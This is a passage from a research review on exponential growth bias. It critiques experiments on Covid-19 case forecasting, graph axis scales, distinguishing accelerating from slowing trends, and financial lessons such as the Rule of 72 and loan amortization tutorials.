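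The forecast ranges came even closer to supplying the answer. Banerjee and Majumdar produced them by fitting an exponential curve to the actual data. A curve fitted only to the first three figures would have given about 3 million cases or more, so the ranges must have relied on data from after day 10. Health officials forecasting a real epidemic would not have had those data. The experiment shows that people move towards a good forecast, but no group received a poor one, so it does not show whether people would have followed that just as readily.

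The mean also doesn't show how widely this group's answers varied. The estimated effect of the forecast range has a standard error of 0.173, against 0.027 for numerical feedback, although the groups were the same size. Some people in the forecast group must therefore have guessed well over a million cases, so the typical guess in the group may have been considerably below 480,460.

The figures are also inconsistent. If the true value was 556,676, the mean estimates in the three most successful groups imply that participants missed between 10% and 14% of the growth, but the table of results gives 0% to 4%. A true value of about 500,000 would fit the results of all five groups. The ranking of the remedies is the same either way, but the best scores are near-perfect only if the lower value is right.

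To test whether people learn anything lasting from feedback, researchers would have to remove it and then give them a new series. Niu and Harvey (2022), in *Outcome feedback reduces over-forecasting of inflation and overconfidence in forecasts*, took the first of these steps in studying a different error, people's tendency to expect more inflation than occurs. Participants who learned the true figure after each forecast overestimated inflation less, and they remained more accurate after the feedback stopped. Feedback could conceivably have a lasting effect on exponential growth bias too, but inflation forecasts err in the opposite direction and do not require compounding over many periods.

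Experience outside the laboratory gives less reason for optimism. *Exponential-growth prediction bias and compliance with safety measures related to COVID-19* (Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar, 2020) covered 334 people in 43 countries, grouped by how many cases their country had reported by 21 March 2020. Participants saw three weekly case numbers from an unnamed country and predicted the next two. On a logarithmic scale, the median participant missed 42% of the growth after one week and 46% after two.

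People in countries with at least 1,000 cases, who had seen an epidemic take off, were more biased than people in countries with fewer than 100. Banerjee and colleagues suspect that people in the harder-hit countries had grown tired of the subject, and found that they also knew less about current case numbers in their own country. The countries differed in many other ways, so the comparison does not prove that experience is useless, but it suggests that daily news is a poor substitute for feedback on one's own forecasts, which hardly anybody writes down and checks.

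In the same experiment, participants who saw the earlier data as numbers were less biased than those who saw it as a graph. In the Indian experiment, however, feedback worked as well on a graph as in numbers, perhaps because people who already know the latest value have less need to read the shape of the curve.

### Investment and economic expectations

Banerjee and Majumdar also gave participants 50 cents at each investment decision, and they could put any amount of it into the unnamed country's stock market. For the investment that paid out on day 35, the baseline group invested 45 cents on average, the group with steps 31 cents, the groups with feedback 16 and 15 cents, and the group with the forecast range 19 cents. People who expected more cases evidently became more cautious.

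However, the comparison with the baseline group is not fair. That group made a single investment for 25 days, whereas the others made four investments for five days each, and people may treat a single decision differently from the last of four. Banerjee and Majumdar nevertheless assume that the steps affected investment only by reducing the bias, and use this assumption to estimate how strongly the bias affects investment. Their estimate implies that removing the whole bias would lower the investment by 81 cents, although nobody had more than 50 cents to invest. With numerical feedback in place of steps, the same calculation gives 31 cents. If steps and feedback both affected investment only by reducing the bias, the two estimates should be similar.

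Comparing only the groups that worked in steps avoids this problem. Over all four decisions, participants with feedback invested about 8 cents less than those with steps alone, and participants with the forecast range invested 11 cents less. These differences may not be due only to the number of cases participants expected, because someone who has just learned four times in a row that their forecasts were wrong has a good reason to gamble less, whatever the subject.

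Banerjee and Majumdar say the remedies helped to "rationalize" investment. But the payout depended on the Nasdaq index, which rose by more than 10% between day 10 and day 35, while cases in the United States multiplied. The participants who understood the epidemic best earned less than those who underestimated it and invested everything. A single episode does not prove that caution was a mistake, but it shows that forecasting infections more accurately does not necessarily help people predict share prices.

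Economic expectations changed too. The baseline group thought, on average, that it would take 7 months to find a comparable job after losing one, while the other groups' averages ranged from 8.2 to 9.5 months. Participants were estimating their own prospects in India, and case numbers from an unnamed foreign country contain little information about those.

Economic expectations also did not vary in line with the bias. Average confidence that growth and employment would recover within a year was 7.1 in the baseline group, 5.9 with steps and 5.6 with numerical feedback, although feedback had removed far more of the bias than steps had. It was only 3.4 with the forecast range, which left about as little bias as feedback did. Perhaps an official-looking forecast of a steep rise is more frightening than a series of corrections.

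### Support for restrictions and compliance

In both American experiments, people who received help supported social distancing more strongly than the control group (p = 0.019 for the warning and p = 0.024 for the steps). These differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but Lammers and colleagues do not report their size, so we cannot tell whether they were large enough to matter. In the experiment with steps, a statistical analysis suggested that the higher estimates accounted for the greater support (p = 0.011). But the researchers did not vary the estimates independently of the steps, so the steps may have increased support in another way, such as by making people think longer about the danger as they wrote down five rapidly growing numbers.

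In the German replication, students in the treatment group approved of contact restrictions by about 0.8 points more than the control group on a scale from 1 to 10, after adjusting for politics, gender and other differences. The differences were smaller and not significant for closing restaurants, compulsory masks, and a mix of classroom and remote teaching. Jäckle and Ettensperger find this pattern plausible, since everybody understands why fewer contacts mean fewer infections, and most people had already accepted masks. It could also be due to chance. Because they tested four measures, a strict correction would require a p-value below 0.0125, and the two tests for contact restrictions gave 0.037 and 0.013.

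The only evidence on actual behaviour is self-reported. In the study of 43 countries, people with more bias reported following safety rules less and were more tolerant of others who broke them. They also reported staying at home and avoiding gatherings less, but wearing masks more often, possibly because people who go out need one. Banerjee and colleagues state that their design cannot show whether the bias causes the behaviour.

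In a later paper, Banerjee and co-authors report that feedback and forecast ranges eliminated the bias among 631 Indian participants, and that the reduction in bias was associated with better self-reported compliance. The 2020 experiment tested the same remedies, and its five main groups also total 631 people, so the later paper is probably a further analysis of those participants rather than a replication.

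Even if the effect on support is real, it does not prove that people judged the situation better. A German student who followed the advice perfectly would have expected 1.6 million infections in the United States on 9 April, but by Banerjee and Majumdar's figures, the country had not reached 560,000 two days later. The student would have compounded correctly and still overestimated infections about threefold, because the doubling time had lengthened. Jäckle and Ettensperger found that students with the highest estimates approved of contact restrictions most, and some of those estimates must have been the furthest from what happened. The students were also judging German rules for November based on American numbers from March.

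Judging a restriction soundly requires knowing how many infections it would prevent and what its drawbacks are. None of these experiments asked participants how many infections the measures would prevent, although the Swiss students made their largest errors in estimating this. Someone who expects a million cases may support a lockdown out of fear, with no idea whether it would prevent a tenth of them or nearly all. Participants may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to hear, particularly after reading a warning that most people underestimate the virus's growth.

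All of these experiments used an epidemic in which compounding correctly gave a higher number of cases, and a higher number was a reason for stricter rules. The results therefore cannot distinguish people who understood the growth better from people who only became more afraid of it. A test with an epidemic that is already slowing would be more convincing. In such an epidemic, people who have learned to double every three days would expect far too many cases, and a good remedy should make them less worried, which could lower their support for stricter rules.

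## Graph experiments: axis scales and trends that level off

Some graphs make it easier than others to see whether an epidemic is still growing exponentially or has begun to slow. In 2020 some news outlets plotted Covid-19 deaths on a linear scale, where equal distances along the axis represent equal amounts. Others used a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal ratios. The results of experiments on the two scales seem to contradict each other, partly because some experiments tested how well people read a graph and others tested how well they extended its trend.

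### The same data on two scales

In the earlier example of 10% growth per period, 100 becomes 673 after 20 periods and 4,526 after 40. On a linear scale, the first 20 periods account for only 13% of the total rise, so the curve looks almost flat before it shoots up. On a logarithmic scale, each half accounts for 50% of the rise and the curve becomes a straight line, because the logarithm of k(1 + r)^t is log k + t log(1 + r). The slope depends only on the growth rate, so two outbreaks that grow equally fast run parallel, even if one started weeks later and is still much smaller.

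Linear growth, such as a quantity that starts at 100 and gains 10 per period, is a straight line on a linear scale. On a logarithmic scale it flattens, and 68% of the line's climb to 500 comes in the first 20 of 40 periods. A reader who knows the scale is logarithmic can tell from the bend that percentage growth is slowing. A reader who mistakes the logarithmic axis for a linear one will think that exponential growth is steady and that steady growth is leveling off.

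### Reading a value and choosing a path

In *Is my visualization better than yours?*, Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023) suspected that each scale causes errors in a different task. They analysed the answers of 95 students in Vilnius, about half studying foreign languages and half computer science. Each student saw invented daily Covid-19 cases for three countries on one of the two scales. Spain had a large early outbreak, the Czech Republic a large one that started later, and Finland a small one.

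| Task | Correct, linear scale | Correct, logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Read Spain's cases on day 6 | 86% | 42% |
| Say in which of two periods Spain's cases rose more | 95% | 42% |
| Say how the gap between two countries changed | 93% | 54% |
| Choose whether Czech cases would follow Spain's path or Finland's | 60% | 96% |

Spain's value on day 6 lay halfway between the marks for 100 and 1,000, which is about 300 on a logarithmic scale, but many students chose 500. In the second task, 52% of those shown the logarithmic scale thought that equal distances on the graph meant equal increases. The computer scientists were more confident than the linguists but did no better.

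The logarithmic scale helped participants choose between the paths because it showed the Czech curve running parallel to Spain's. On the linear scale, the Czech curve was still low and looked more like Finland's, and 60% correct is not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

The logarithmic scale did not help nearly as much when students had to predict a number. The correct answer for Czech cases on day 10 was 640. With the linear scale, linguists predicted 282 on average and computer scientists 414, which is a little over half the correct number overall. The regression puts the average with the logarithmic scale 756 cases higher than with the linear scale, at roughly 1,100, or about 1.7 times the correct number.

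Some of the overestimation probably came from misreading the logarithmic axis. A student who imagined the point for day 10 at the right height, but read the axis between 100 and 1,000 as linear, would have answered about 825. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues recommend logarithmic scales for predictions, but their evidence supports these scales only for recognising which path a trend is on, and it comes from one question with two possible answers.

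### A lesson of two slides

The same students then saw two slides about their scale. Those with the logarithmic scale learned that each main label was ten times the one before and that the small marks between them were unevenly spaced. Those with the linear scale learned that outbreaks can differ in size and timing, and that they should compare the three curves with this in mind. Both groups then answered the same questions again, using graphs with more labels and gridlines.

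| Task | Languages, before and after | Computer science, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Read a value (logarithmic) | 50% → 58% | 35% → 89% |
| Compare two increases (logarithmic) | 42% → 73% | 42% → 96% |
| Judge the gap between countries (logarithmic) | 50% → 54% | 58% → 89% |
| Predict day 10, average answer (linear; correct: 640) | 282 → 406 | 414 → 615 |

With the linear scale, the share of correct path choices also rose from 61% to 93%, and both groups improved by similar amounts. Apart from this, the computer scientists improved far more than the other group. Their training had not prevented their errors, but it apparently helped them use an explanation. A short note in a newspaper on how to read its logarithmic graph may therefore mainly help readers who know some mathematics.

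It is uncertain how much of the gain came from the lesson. No group took the test twice without the lesson, and the extra labels alone would have made some values easier to read. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues also think the slides may simply have made students look more carefully. The second test followed immediately and used the same data, so it did not measure whether the gain lasts.

### Why the studies of scale disagree

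Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021) favour the logarithmic scale in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*. In April 2020 they showed 122 volunteers the first 20 days of invented outbreaks and asked them to predict the number of cases on day 30. Each person saw five outbreaks on both scales, once with an axis ending at 1,000 and once at 10,000. The outbreaks grew by an average of 31% to 38% a day, but the rate fell steadily, as it had in the real epidemic.

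With a logarithmic scale, the average estimate was close to correct for the slowest outbreak, and better than with a linear scale for the two slowest. For the three faster outbreaks, estimates were clearly worse only on the linear graph with the taller axis, where the first 20 days occupied a small strip at the bottom, so the growth was hard to see. The length of the axis made no such difference on the logarithmic scale.

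Ryan and Evers (2021), in *Graphs with logarithmic axes distort lay judgments*, reached the opposite conclusion. They asked 266 American online workers to predict coronavirus cases in four countries 1, 3, 5 and 10 days ahead, and 403 others to do the same for an invented country with exactly exponential growth. The logarithmic scale increased the average absolute error by about 14,000 cases in the first study and 900 in the second. Neither difference was significant in their preregistered analysis, which they later judged unsuitable because it kept extreme answers and had too little statistical power.

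In the two studies, the logarithmic scale seems to have made answers less accurate without pushing them consistently up or down, so the data do not show that it makes exponential growth bias worse. It made overestimates more common with the real data and less common with the invented data, and it did not significantly change the average prediction in either study. Across both scales, 77% of predictions were too low in the first study and 72% in the second.

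Both teams asked people to predict numbers, so the distinction between reading and predicting cannot by itself explain the conflict. But a prediction also requires reading the graph, and the two experiments differed in how hard that was. Hutzler and colleagues explained logarithmic scales to everybody beforehand and asked for predictions ten days ahead, when compounding matters a great deal. Half of the predictions that Ryan and Evers collected were for one or three days ahead. In their study with real data, the average prediction was 31,200 cases too low for the next day and 45,635 too low for the tenth. Hardly any of the next-day error can come from a failure to compound, so most of what this study measured was probably trouble reading the current value.

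The teams also measured error differently. Hutzler and colleagues averaged the estimates as percentages of the correct number, so high and low answers cancelled out, whereas Ryan and Evers averaged absolute errors. A logarithmic scale could therefore remove the average bias in one experiment and fail to improve accuracy in another.

A larger experiment also found that many people misread logarithmic graphs. In *The scale of COVID-19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020) showed 2,074 American adults the country's Covid-19 deaths up to 18 April 2020, on either a linear or a logarithmic scale. About 84% of the linear group correctly identified which of two weeks had the larger increase in deaths, compared with 41% of the logarithmic group. For an invented infection, which participants could not have read about in the news, the shares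 were 92% and 10%. When participants predicted deaths a week ahead, 41% of the linear group and 30% of the logarithmic group gave figures within the likely range calculated by a statistical model. The logarithmic group's predictions were higher.

Experts also struggle with logarithmic scales. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* cites a survey by Menge and colleagues of members of the largest American organisation of professional ecologists. In it, 93% interpreted linear graphs correctly, but only 56% did so when both axes were logarithmic. Graphs of growth over time usually have at most one logarithmic axis, which is easier to read than two, so the 56% figure does not carry over directly to them.

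Researchers can separate errors in judging the trend from errors in reading the axis by asking people to point to where the next value will lie, which does not require reading labels. Ciccione and colleagues compared pointing with naming a number, on both scales and with different amounts of noise. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues report that the scale, the noise, how people answered and their mathematical knowledge all influenced the bias. People overestimated on the logarithmic scale when the exponential data contained no noise, which was also true of the data in the Vilnius experiment. Real data are rarely so smooth, so the overestimates in Vilnius may be larger than ordinary graphs would produce.

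### Effects of the scale on opinions

The scale can also change how alarming the same figures look. In a further study with 891 participants, Ryan and Evers found that people who saw logarithmic graphs rated growth and danger lower, supported restrictions less, and stated weaker intentions to wear masks and keep their distance. The effects on danger ratings and support for restrictions were larger when the graph also included the ten countries with the most cases. *Logarithmic Axis Graphs Distort Lay Judgment*, an earlier version of the paper, advises using logarithmic graphs for the public only when necessary.

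Romano and colleagues' results are less clear. People shown the linear scale were more worried about the health crisis and wanted businesses to stay closed for longer, but they supported the closures less and expected to wear masks less often. These differences were significant only after the researchers adjusted for other answers, including how well people had understood the graph. Because the scale affects understanding, that adjustment may have distorted the comparison. They also cite a Canadian study that found no effect of the scale on respondents.

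### A graph that people could ignore

Levy and Tasoff tested a graphical aid in their representative American sample. After ten questions about the value of assets, 185 participants saw a graph beneath each further question and 384 did not. The graph plotted the growth of $100 at the relevant interest rate, for as many periods as the participant chose. On the simplest questions, the graph made the answer almost trivial to find.

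The graph made no measurable difference. The distribution of α, the parameter for how much of the interest a person compounds, did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.618). Among people who had completely ignored compounding in the first ten questions, 59% of those with the graph and 62% of those without it did so again.

Many of Levy and Tasoff's participants probably trusted their own method and saw no reason to consult the graph. They could simply type an answer, while the students in Vilnius had to go through the slides before continuing. Better graphs may thus do little for people who don't suspect they need one. Levy and Tasoff suggest instead that anyone who would have benefited from the graph was already using other tools, but this fits their own figures poorly, since only 6% of participants reported using an online calculator and a third had ignored compounding.

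### Raising only the right estimates

Most tests of remedies count higher estimates as an improvement, which is valid only when growth continues at a constant percentage. Suppose three quantities have each risen from 100 to 200 in ten years, one exponentially, one linearly and one with growth that is levelling off. In the next ten years they reach 400, 300 and 250 respectively. Someone who estimates 300 for all three is wrong by 100, 0 and 50. If a remedy leads this person to estimate 400 every time, the errors become 0, 100 and 150. The total error has risen from 150 to 250, but the remedy would appear completely successful in an experiment that used only the exponential series.

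A good remedy should raise the first estimate without raising the other two, so people must also recognise the kind of growth. Recognising it matters as much as calculating correctly for AI progress, where researchers dispute whether some trends are levelling off. The earlier epidemic experiments did not compare different kinds of growth, but Romano and colleagues' results are concerning. American deaths were rising roughly in a straight line by late April 2020, and the logarithmic scale made predictions higher and less accurate.

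Ciccione and colleagues included linear series, which people continued precisely and almost without bias. This means that many people have no general tendency to guess too low, so a remedy that simply encourages higher guesses would worsen estimates that are already good.

### Choosing between accelerating and slowing trends

In *Understanding patterns of accumulation*, Boz-Yılmaz and Boduroglu (2024) directly tested whether people can tell the kinds of growth apart. Each of their 640 participants, most of them students or graduates in Turkey, saw two curves that had reached the same total after 20 weeks. In one version of the task, participants judged which of two music videos would go viral. In the other, they judged which of two countries would reach 75% vaccination first. Each country had 10 million people, of whom 2 million had received a vaccine.

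The curves were linear, saturating or "exponential". The "exponential" curve was actually a cubic function, which accelerates but grows by a smaller percentage each week. The saturating curve was a square-root function, so it kept slowing without reaching a ceiling. If the vaccination curves had continued, the cubic one would have reached 75% in week 31, the linear one in week 75 and the saturating one in week 281.

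Despite these huge differences, only about 65% of participants chose correctly when one of the curves was the accelerating one. When they compared the linear curve with the saturating one, 57% chose correctly, where guessing would have given 50%. Among those who explained their choice by the rate of increase, 95% were right, compared with only two of the 82 people who mentioned the early or middle part of the curves. This second group had evidently favored the saturating curve because it rose quickly at first. The experiment therefore found that participants overestimated slowing growth, in addition to the familiar underestimation of accelerating growth.

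In a second experiment with 545 participants, one group first estimated both totals in week 25, five weeks after the curves ended. Another group first read the week 19 totals from the graph, and a third made the choice without either task. Forecasting improved the choice between countries, while the improvement for videos just missed significance (p = 0.052). In the comparison of linear and saturating vaccination curves, 84% chose correctly after forecasting, compared with 52% without a forecast. Reading values from the graph did not significantly improve choices, so the additional attention alone cannot explain the result.

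The forecasts themselves were often poor. Among participants who compared an accelerating vaccination curve with a saturating one, 35 of 42 put the saturating total in the right quarter of the answer scale, but only 19 did so for the accelerating one. The accelerating total was 3.9 million on a scale that ended at 4 million, so the other 23 must all have guessed too low. People evidently do not need an accurate number to notice which trend is pulling ahead, so an intermediate forecast may help them choose between trends even when much of the numerical bias remains.

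### Tables, graphs and a slowing epidemic

In *How well do ordinary Americans forecast the growth of COVID-19?*, Fansher, Adkins and colleagues (2022) tested numerical forecasts for two stages of the same epidemic. Across three experiments, 1,565 participants saw five cumulative case totals, about a week apart, and forecast the totals 3, 6 and 9 days later. The case totals appeared in a table, a line graph or, in the first two experiments only, the text of a news article. The series ending on 27 March 2020 was close to exponential, while the one ending on 7 April had begun to straighten.

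| Total after nine days | Series to 27 March | Series to 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| Last total shown | 97,000 | 394,000 |
| If the latest daily increase continued | 197,000 | 662,000 |
| If the latest percentage growth continued | 769,000 | 976,000 |
| Actual total | 341,000 | 678,000 |
| Average forecast from a graph | 263,000 | 807,000 |
| Average forecast from text | 278,000 | 796,000 |
| Average forecast from a table | 281,000 | 718,000 |

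All the average forecasts fell between a straight line and constant percentage growth. They were too low in March and too high in April, when cases were rising almost linearly. Compounding at the latest rate would have given a forecast more than twice the actual total in March and 44% above it in April. Teaching people to compound would therefore have turned the March underestimate into a larger overestimate.

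A good remedy should reduce both underestimates and overestimates, and tables did. Compared with graphs, they raised the average forecast for the March series and lowered it for the April series. The improvement was modest in March, when the table group still missed the actual total by 60,000 cases, but in April tables removed about two-thirds of the overestimate.

Americans might have become more alarmed between the two experiments, so Fansher and colleagues later showed both series to new participants as data from an unnamed country. People again guessed too low for the first series and, by the ninth day, too high for the second. Tables again reduced both errors. The change from underestimation to overestimation was therefore probably caused by the shape of the data rather than the news at the time.

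The reason tables helped is less certain. Fansher and colleagues suggest that people may notice that a growing total gains roughly one digit each week and continue the pattern. This would also explain the lower forecasts in April, when the totals had stopped gaining digits. But people who read the same numbers in the text of an article overestimated the April series almost as much as those who saw a graph. Perhaps the numbers are easier to compare in a column.

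In the first two experiments, people were also slightly more confident in forecasts from graphs, by about 3 points on a 100-point scale, but this did not hold for the March series in the third. A greater worry is that the researchers removed 400 of the 1,198 participants in the first experiment for forecasting a cumulative total lower than one already reached, which is impossible. The results therefore describe people who understood the task, and a real audience would include many who don't.

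Specialists can choose graphs that make a slowdown easier to detect. *Alternative graphical displays for the monitoring of epidemic outbreaks* recommends plotting the logarithm of new cases against the logarithm of all cases so far. At a constant growth rate r, new cases are always the fraction r/(1 + r) of the total, so the points form a straight line with a slope of 1. When percentage growth slows, the points fall below that line. This check is useful because, as Chowell and Viboud (2016) point out in *Is it growing exponentially fast?*, modellers often assume that early growth is exponential. The graph is less promising for the general public because it has two logarithmic axes, the format that 44% of the ecologists misread.

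## Teaching experiments and how long their effects last

A lesson on exponential growth could help people who see a growth rate when nobody has converted it into a doubling time, chosen a graph or divided the estimate into steps for them. But they have to remember the lesson and notice when it applies. Most of the teaching experiments come from household finance, where the growing quantity is a savings balance or a price and the growth rate is fixed. Few of them retested people on a later day.

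### The Rule of 72

Such lessons often include the Rule of 72, which Schonger and Sele recommend to readers of case numbers. Dividing 72 by the growth rate in percent gives the approximate doubling time. Savings that earn 6% a year double in about 12 years, so $1,000 doubles three times in 36 years and becomes about $8,000. The exact amount is $8,147. Dividing 72 by the doubling time gives the approximate growth rate, so savings must earn about 8% a year to double in 9 years.

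The number 72 comes from the exact formula for the doubling time, ln 2 / ln(1 + r), where r is the growth rate. For small r, ln(1 + r) is close to r − r²/2, so the doubling time multiplied by the growth rate in percent, p, is about 69.3 + 0.35p. This is 72 when p is near 8. The rule slightly overestimates the doubling time for slower growth and underestimates it for faster growth.

| Growth per period | Doubling time by the rule | Exact doubling time | Error |
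|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 72 | 69.7 | +3% |
| 8% | 9 | 9.0 | 0% |
| 13% | 5.5 | 5.7 | −2% |
| 26% | 2.8 | 3.0 | −8% |
| 50% | 1.44 | 1.71 | −16% |
| 100% | 0.72 | 1 | −28% |

The error grows when people use the rule of 72 to estimate an amount. *How to Decrease the Amortization Bias* (Foltice, 2015) reports that these estimates fall within 10% of the correct value for rates up to 13% and periods up to 32 years. At 20% over 32 years, the estimate would be 39% too high. Adding 1 to the 72 for every 3 percentage points above 8% removes most of the error (at 26%, the doubling time is 78 / 26 = 3 years), but people then have one more step to remember.

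Eric Eisenstein and Stephen Hoch tried a short tutorial on the rule in 2007, and Foltice lists it among the simple and cheap ways to reduce exponential growth bias. A later experiment tested the effects of such a lesson much more thoroughly.

### Two prices for the same payment

In *Evaluating Deliberative Competence*, Ambuehl, Bernheim and Lusardi (2021) object to the two usual ways of judging a financial lesson. A higher test score does not prove that people use their knowledge when making decisions, and people who save more after a lesson may only be doing what the teacher told them.

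In their own method, people price the same future payment twice. In the simple description, the researchers promise to pay $20 in 36 days. In the complex one, they promise the proceeds of $10 invested for 36 days at 2% a day, compounded daily, which also come to about $20. Participants choose between each promise and various sums paid almost immediately, which shows how much they value the promise. Impatience, or distrust of the researchers, lowers both values. Someone who understands compounding should therefore value both promises equally, and a gap between the two values shows a misunderstanding.

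The gap also shows how much the misunderstanding can cost. Suppose a woman values the $20 at $15 today but the investment at only $12. If somebody offers her the investment for just over $12, she will turn it down and miss a gain of almost $3. If a lesson raises her valuation of the investment to $18, she no longer undervalues it, but she would now pay nearly $18 for something worth $15 to her, so she can lose just as much as before. Ambuehl and colleagues therefore average the size of the gaps and ignore their direction.

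### The lesson with and without practice

The lesson was a narrated video based on a popular investment guide. It explained compound interest with a short calculation, taught the Rule of 72 with five examples, and urged viewers to be frugal. In 2014, one group of American Mechanical Turk workers watched it straight through, while a control group watched a video about index funds. In 2018, new participants watched the same lesson in three parts, each followed by practice questions with individual feedback from a computer program. For example, if an answer matched the result for simple interest, the program identified the likely mistake, explained it and suggested how to begin the correct calculation. The 2018 control group had a lesson on diversification, also with practice.

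All participants then priced ten payments in both descriptions and took a test. They could use calculators and the internet. Each had a 75% chance of having one of their choices carried out with real money. The investments ran for 36 or 72 days to make the Rule of 72 easy to apply.

| Group | Correct test answers | Price, complex description | Price, simple description | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
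| 2014, control | 39% | 59 | 72 | 24.4 |
| 2014, lesson | 68% | 73 | 73 | 22.9 |
| 2018, control | 37% | 60 | 73 | 25.7 |
| 2018, lesson with practice | 69% | 75 | 80 | 18.6 |

By the usual standards, the two lessons worked equally well. Both raised test scores by about 30 percentage points and the price of the investment by about 15 cents per dollar of the future payment. In 2014 the lesson even removed the average bias, since the two prices were almost identical afterwards. Yet the average gap hardly shrank, because the lesson had raised the price for everybody, including people who had already judged the investment correctly or too favourably. In the control groups, about 40% of the valuations showed no underestimation.

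When the lesson included practice and feedback, it raised the price only among people who would otherwise have underestimated the investment. The average gap fell by 7.1 cents (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 10.6), or more than a quarter, compared with 1.6 cents (−3.1 to 6.3) for the lesson alone. Someone who has only watched a video may remember little more than that 2% a day amounts to a lot, whereas someone who has just worked through several examples knows roughly how much.

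The evidence that practice made the difference is weaker than the evidence that the second lesson worked. The two confidence intervals overlap, and participants were not randomly assigned to the lessons. The experiments took place four years apart, and the later participants were on average five years older and had higher incomes. Ambuehl and colleagues did analyze the combined data, and they attribute the difference to the lessons rather than to the participants. Practice also took more time, and the experiment cannot separate its effect from that of the feedback.

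The lesson with practice also raised the price participants put on the simple promise by about 8 cents, although that promise involves no compounding. They had apparently become more patient or more trusting in general. When the researchers corrected for this by dividing the gaps by the simple price, the advantage of the lesson with practice grew and the intervals no longer overlapped.

### Exhortation without understanding

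The video contained a good deal of rhetoric. It opened with a remark attributed to Albert Einstein, that compound interest is the most powerful force in the universe. It also called compounding a miracle and described small investments that had grown into millions. To find out what the rhetoric contributed, Ambuehl and colleagues showed shortened versions of the video to two further groups in 2014. One version kept the explanation and the Rule of 72 but dropped the rhetoric. The other kept the rhetoric and the opening explanation but dropped the rule.

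| Video | Correct test answers (of 5) | Price, complex description | Price, simple description | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 2.0 | 59 | 72 | 24.4 |
| Full lesson | 3.4 | 73 | 73 | 22.9 |
| Without rhetoric | 3.2 | 63 | 72 | 22.0 |
| Without the rule | 2.5 | 78 | 78 | 19.8 |

People who learned the rule without the rhetoric did nearly as well on the test as those who got the full lesson, but their prices did not differ significantly from the control group's. People who heard the rhetoric without the rule learned much less and raised their prices the most. The full lesson therefore changed choices mainly through its rhetoric. *A Method for Evaluating the Quality of Financial Decision Making* (Ambuehl, Bernheim and Lusardi, 2014), an earlier version of the work, adds that the lesson without rhetoric made people rely less on simple interest, but they made other mistakes instead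 of compounding correctly.

The test partly measured whether people remembered the rule. One question asked what annual return would double an investment in four years and offered whole percentages from 15 to 20. The rule gives 18%, but the exact return is 18.9%, so someone who compounded correctly would choose 19%.

The version without the rule also reduced the average gap by 4.7 cents (p = 0.031), more than either of the other videos shown that year. This is hard to reconcile with the conclusion that teaching improves decisions only with practice. Ambuehl and colleagues call the improvement fortuitous and explain, plausibly, that most people underestimated the investment, so raising their estimates helped more of them than it harmed. The same push would make matters worse in an audience that mostly judged growth correctly or overestimated it.

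Rhetoric of this kind easily leads people to overreact, because it tells them which way to change their estimate but not by how much. The warning that Lammers and colleagues gave their American participants was partly like this, but it also included a doubling time that people could use to calculate. According to Ambuehl and colleagues, a teaching trial in rural China also changed people's saving by amounts that bore little relation to how much each person needed to change.

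### Formulas and charts

In *Exponential Growth Bias in an Inflationary World* (Foltice, 2025), 354 American adults estimated what $30,000 in savings would grow to and what a $30,000 car would cost after years of inflation, which are the same calculation. At 10% for 30 years, the correct answer is $523,482. Without a calculator, the median estimate was $125,000 for the savings and $120,000 for the car; $120,000 is exactly what straight-line growth would give. With a calculator, only about a third of the answers were correct.

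The participants then took a 5-to-10-minute tutorial. Half of them learned the formula for compound growth, and the other half used a spreadsheet with interactive charts. Afterwards, 64% of answers were correct when people could use these tools. The charts worked at least as well as the formula, with 68% of answers correct compared with 60.5%.

The estimates made without tools are harder to interpret. Foltice scores each estimate on a scale where 0 is correct, 1 is the straight-line answer and negative scores are overestimates. After the tutorial, the average score for savings was 0.03, but the median was 0.66. Some very high estimates pulled the average down to nearly zero, while most of the bias remained in the median estimate. For the 30-year question at 10%, a score of 0.66 corresponds to an estimate of about $190,000, while the correct answer is $523,482. For inflation, the median estimate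 was correct and the average score showed slight overestimation (−0.19, p < 0.10).

Even these gains may not reflect a better intuition for growth. Both tutorials included an example in which $30,000 grows to $352,112 in 32 years at 8%. People who remembered it had a good starting point for questions about $30,000 over 30 years. The study also had no untaught control group, so some of the improvement could have come from answering similar questions a second time.

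*In Equations We Trust?* (Foltice and Langer, 2016) gives more reason to think that knowing the formula helps people's intuition. Participants who knew the formula for compound savings made less biased estimates of both savings and debts without a calculator, even though they did not know the formula for debts. People who can use a formula may simply be better with numbers, so this comparison does not prove that learning the formula reduced the bias.

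Some participants also applied a version of the savings formula to loans that the borrower was paying off. They concluded that the remaining debt was far larger than the original loan, which is impossible if the borrower makes the regular payments. They had learned how to compound without learning when it applies. None of the lessons described here taught people to recognise growth that levels off, so someone who has learned to compound could make the same mistake with that kind of trend.

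### Three weeks after the lesson

To measure a remedy's durability, researchers have to test people again later, without a reminder, and see how much of the effect remains. Foltice did this with 251 business students at the University of Münster, who attended a tutorial and returned about three weeks later without knowing they would face the same questions again.

The tutorials dealt with a related error about loans. Early payments are mostly interest, so the debt shrinks slowly at first and faster later, but people tend to assume that it shrinks by the same amount each month. After 15 years of monthly payments on a 30-year loan of $200,000 at 10%, the borrower still owes about $163,000, not the $100,000 that a steady decline would leave. Foltice chose this error because over 90% of the students could already calculate compound savings, but none knew the formula for loans.

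All three loan tutorials began with a warning about the error and a graph of a shrinking debt. One group then practised on at least eight loans and saw the correct answer after each estimate. A second group learned to add the interest rate to the straight-line answer, which gives 50% + 10% = 60% of the loan in the example, or $120,000. A third group learned to multiply the interest rate by the length of the loan in decades before adding it, which gives 80%, or $160,000. Students who had a tutorial on savings were the control group.

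| Group | Median improvement, same day | Median improvement, three weeks later | Students with any improvement after three weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.00 | 0.00 | 50% |
| Practice | 0.60 | 0.24 | 83% |
| Either rule | 0.54 | 0.10 | 56% |

Improvements are measured on the scale described above, where moving from the straight-line answer to the correct one counts as 1. The three tutorials together improved the median student's answers by 0.57 on the first day but by only 0.17 three weeks later, so about 70% of the gain had disappeared. The remaining difference from the control group was significant only at the 10% level. The share of students who had improved was barely higher among those who had learned a rule than in the control group, where half improved by chance or by practising on the questions.

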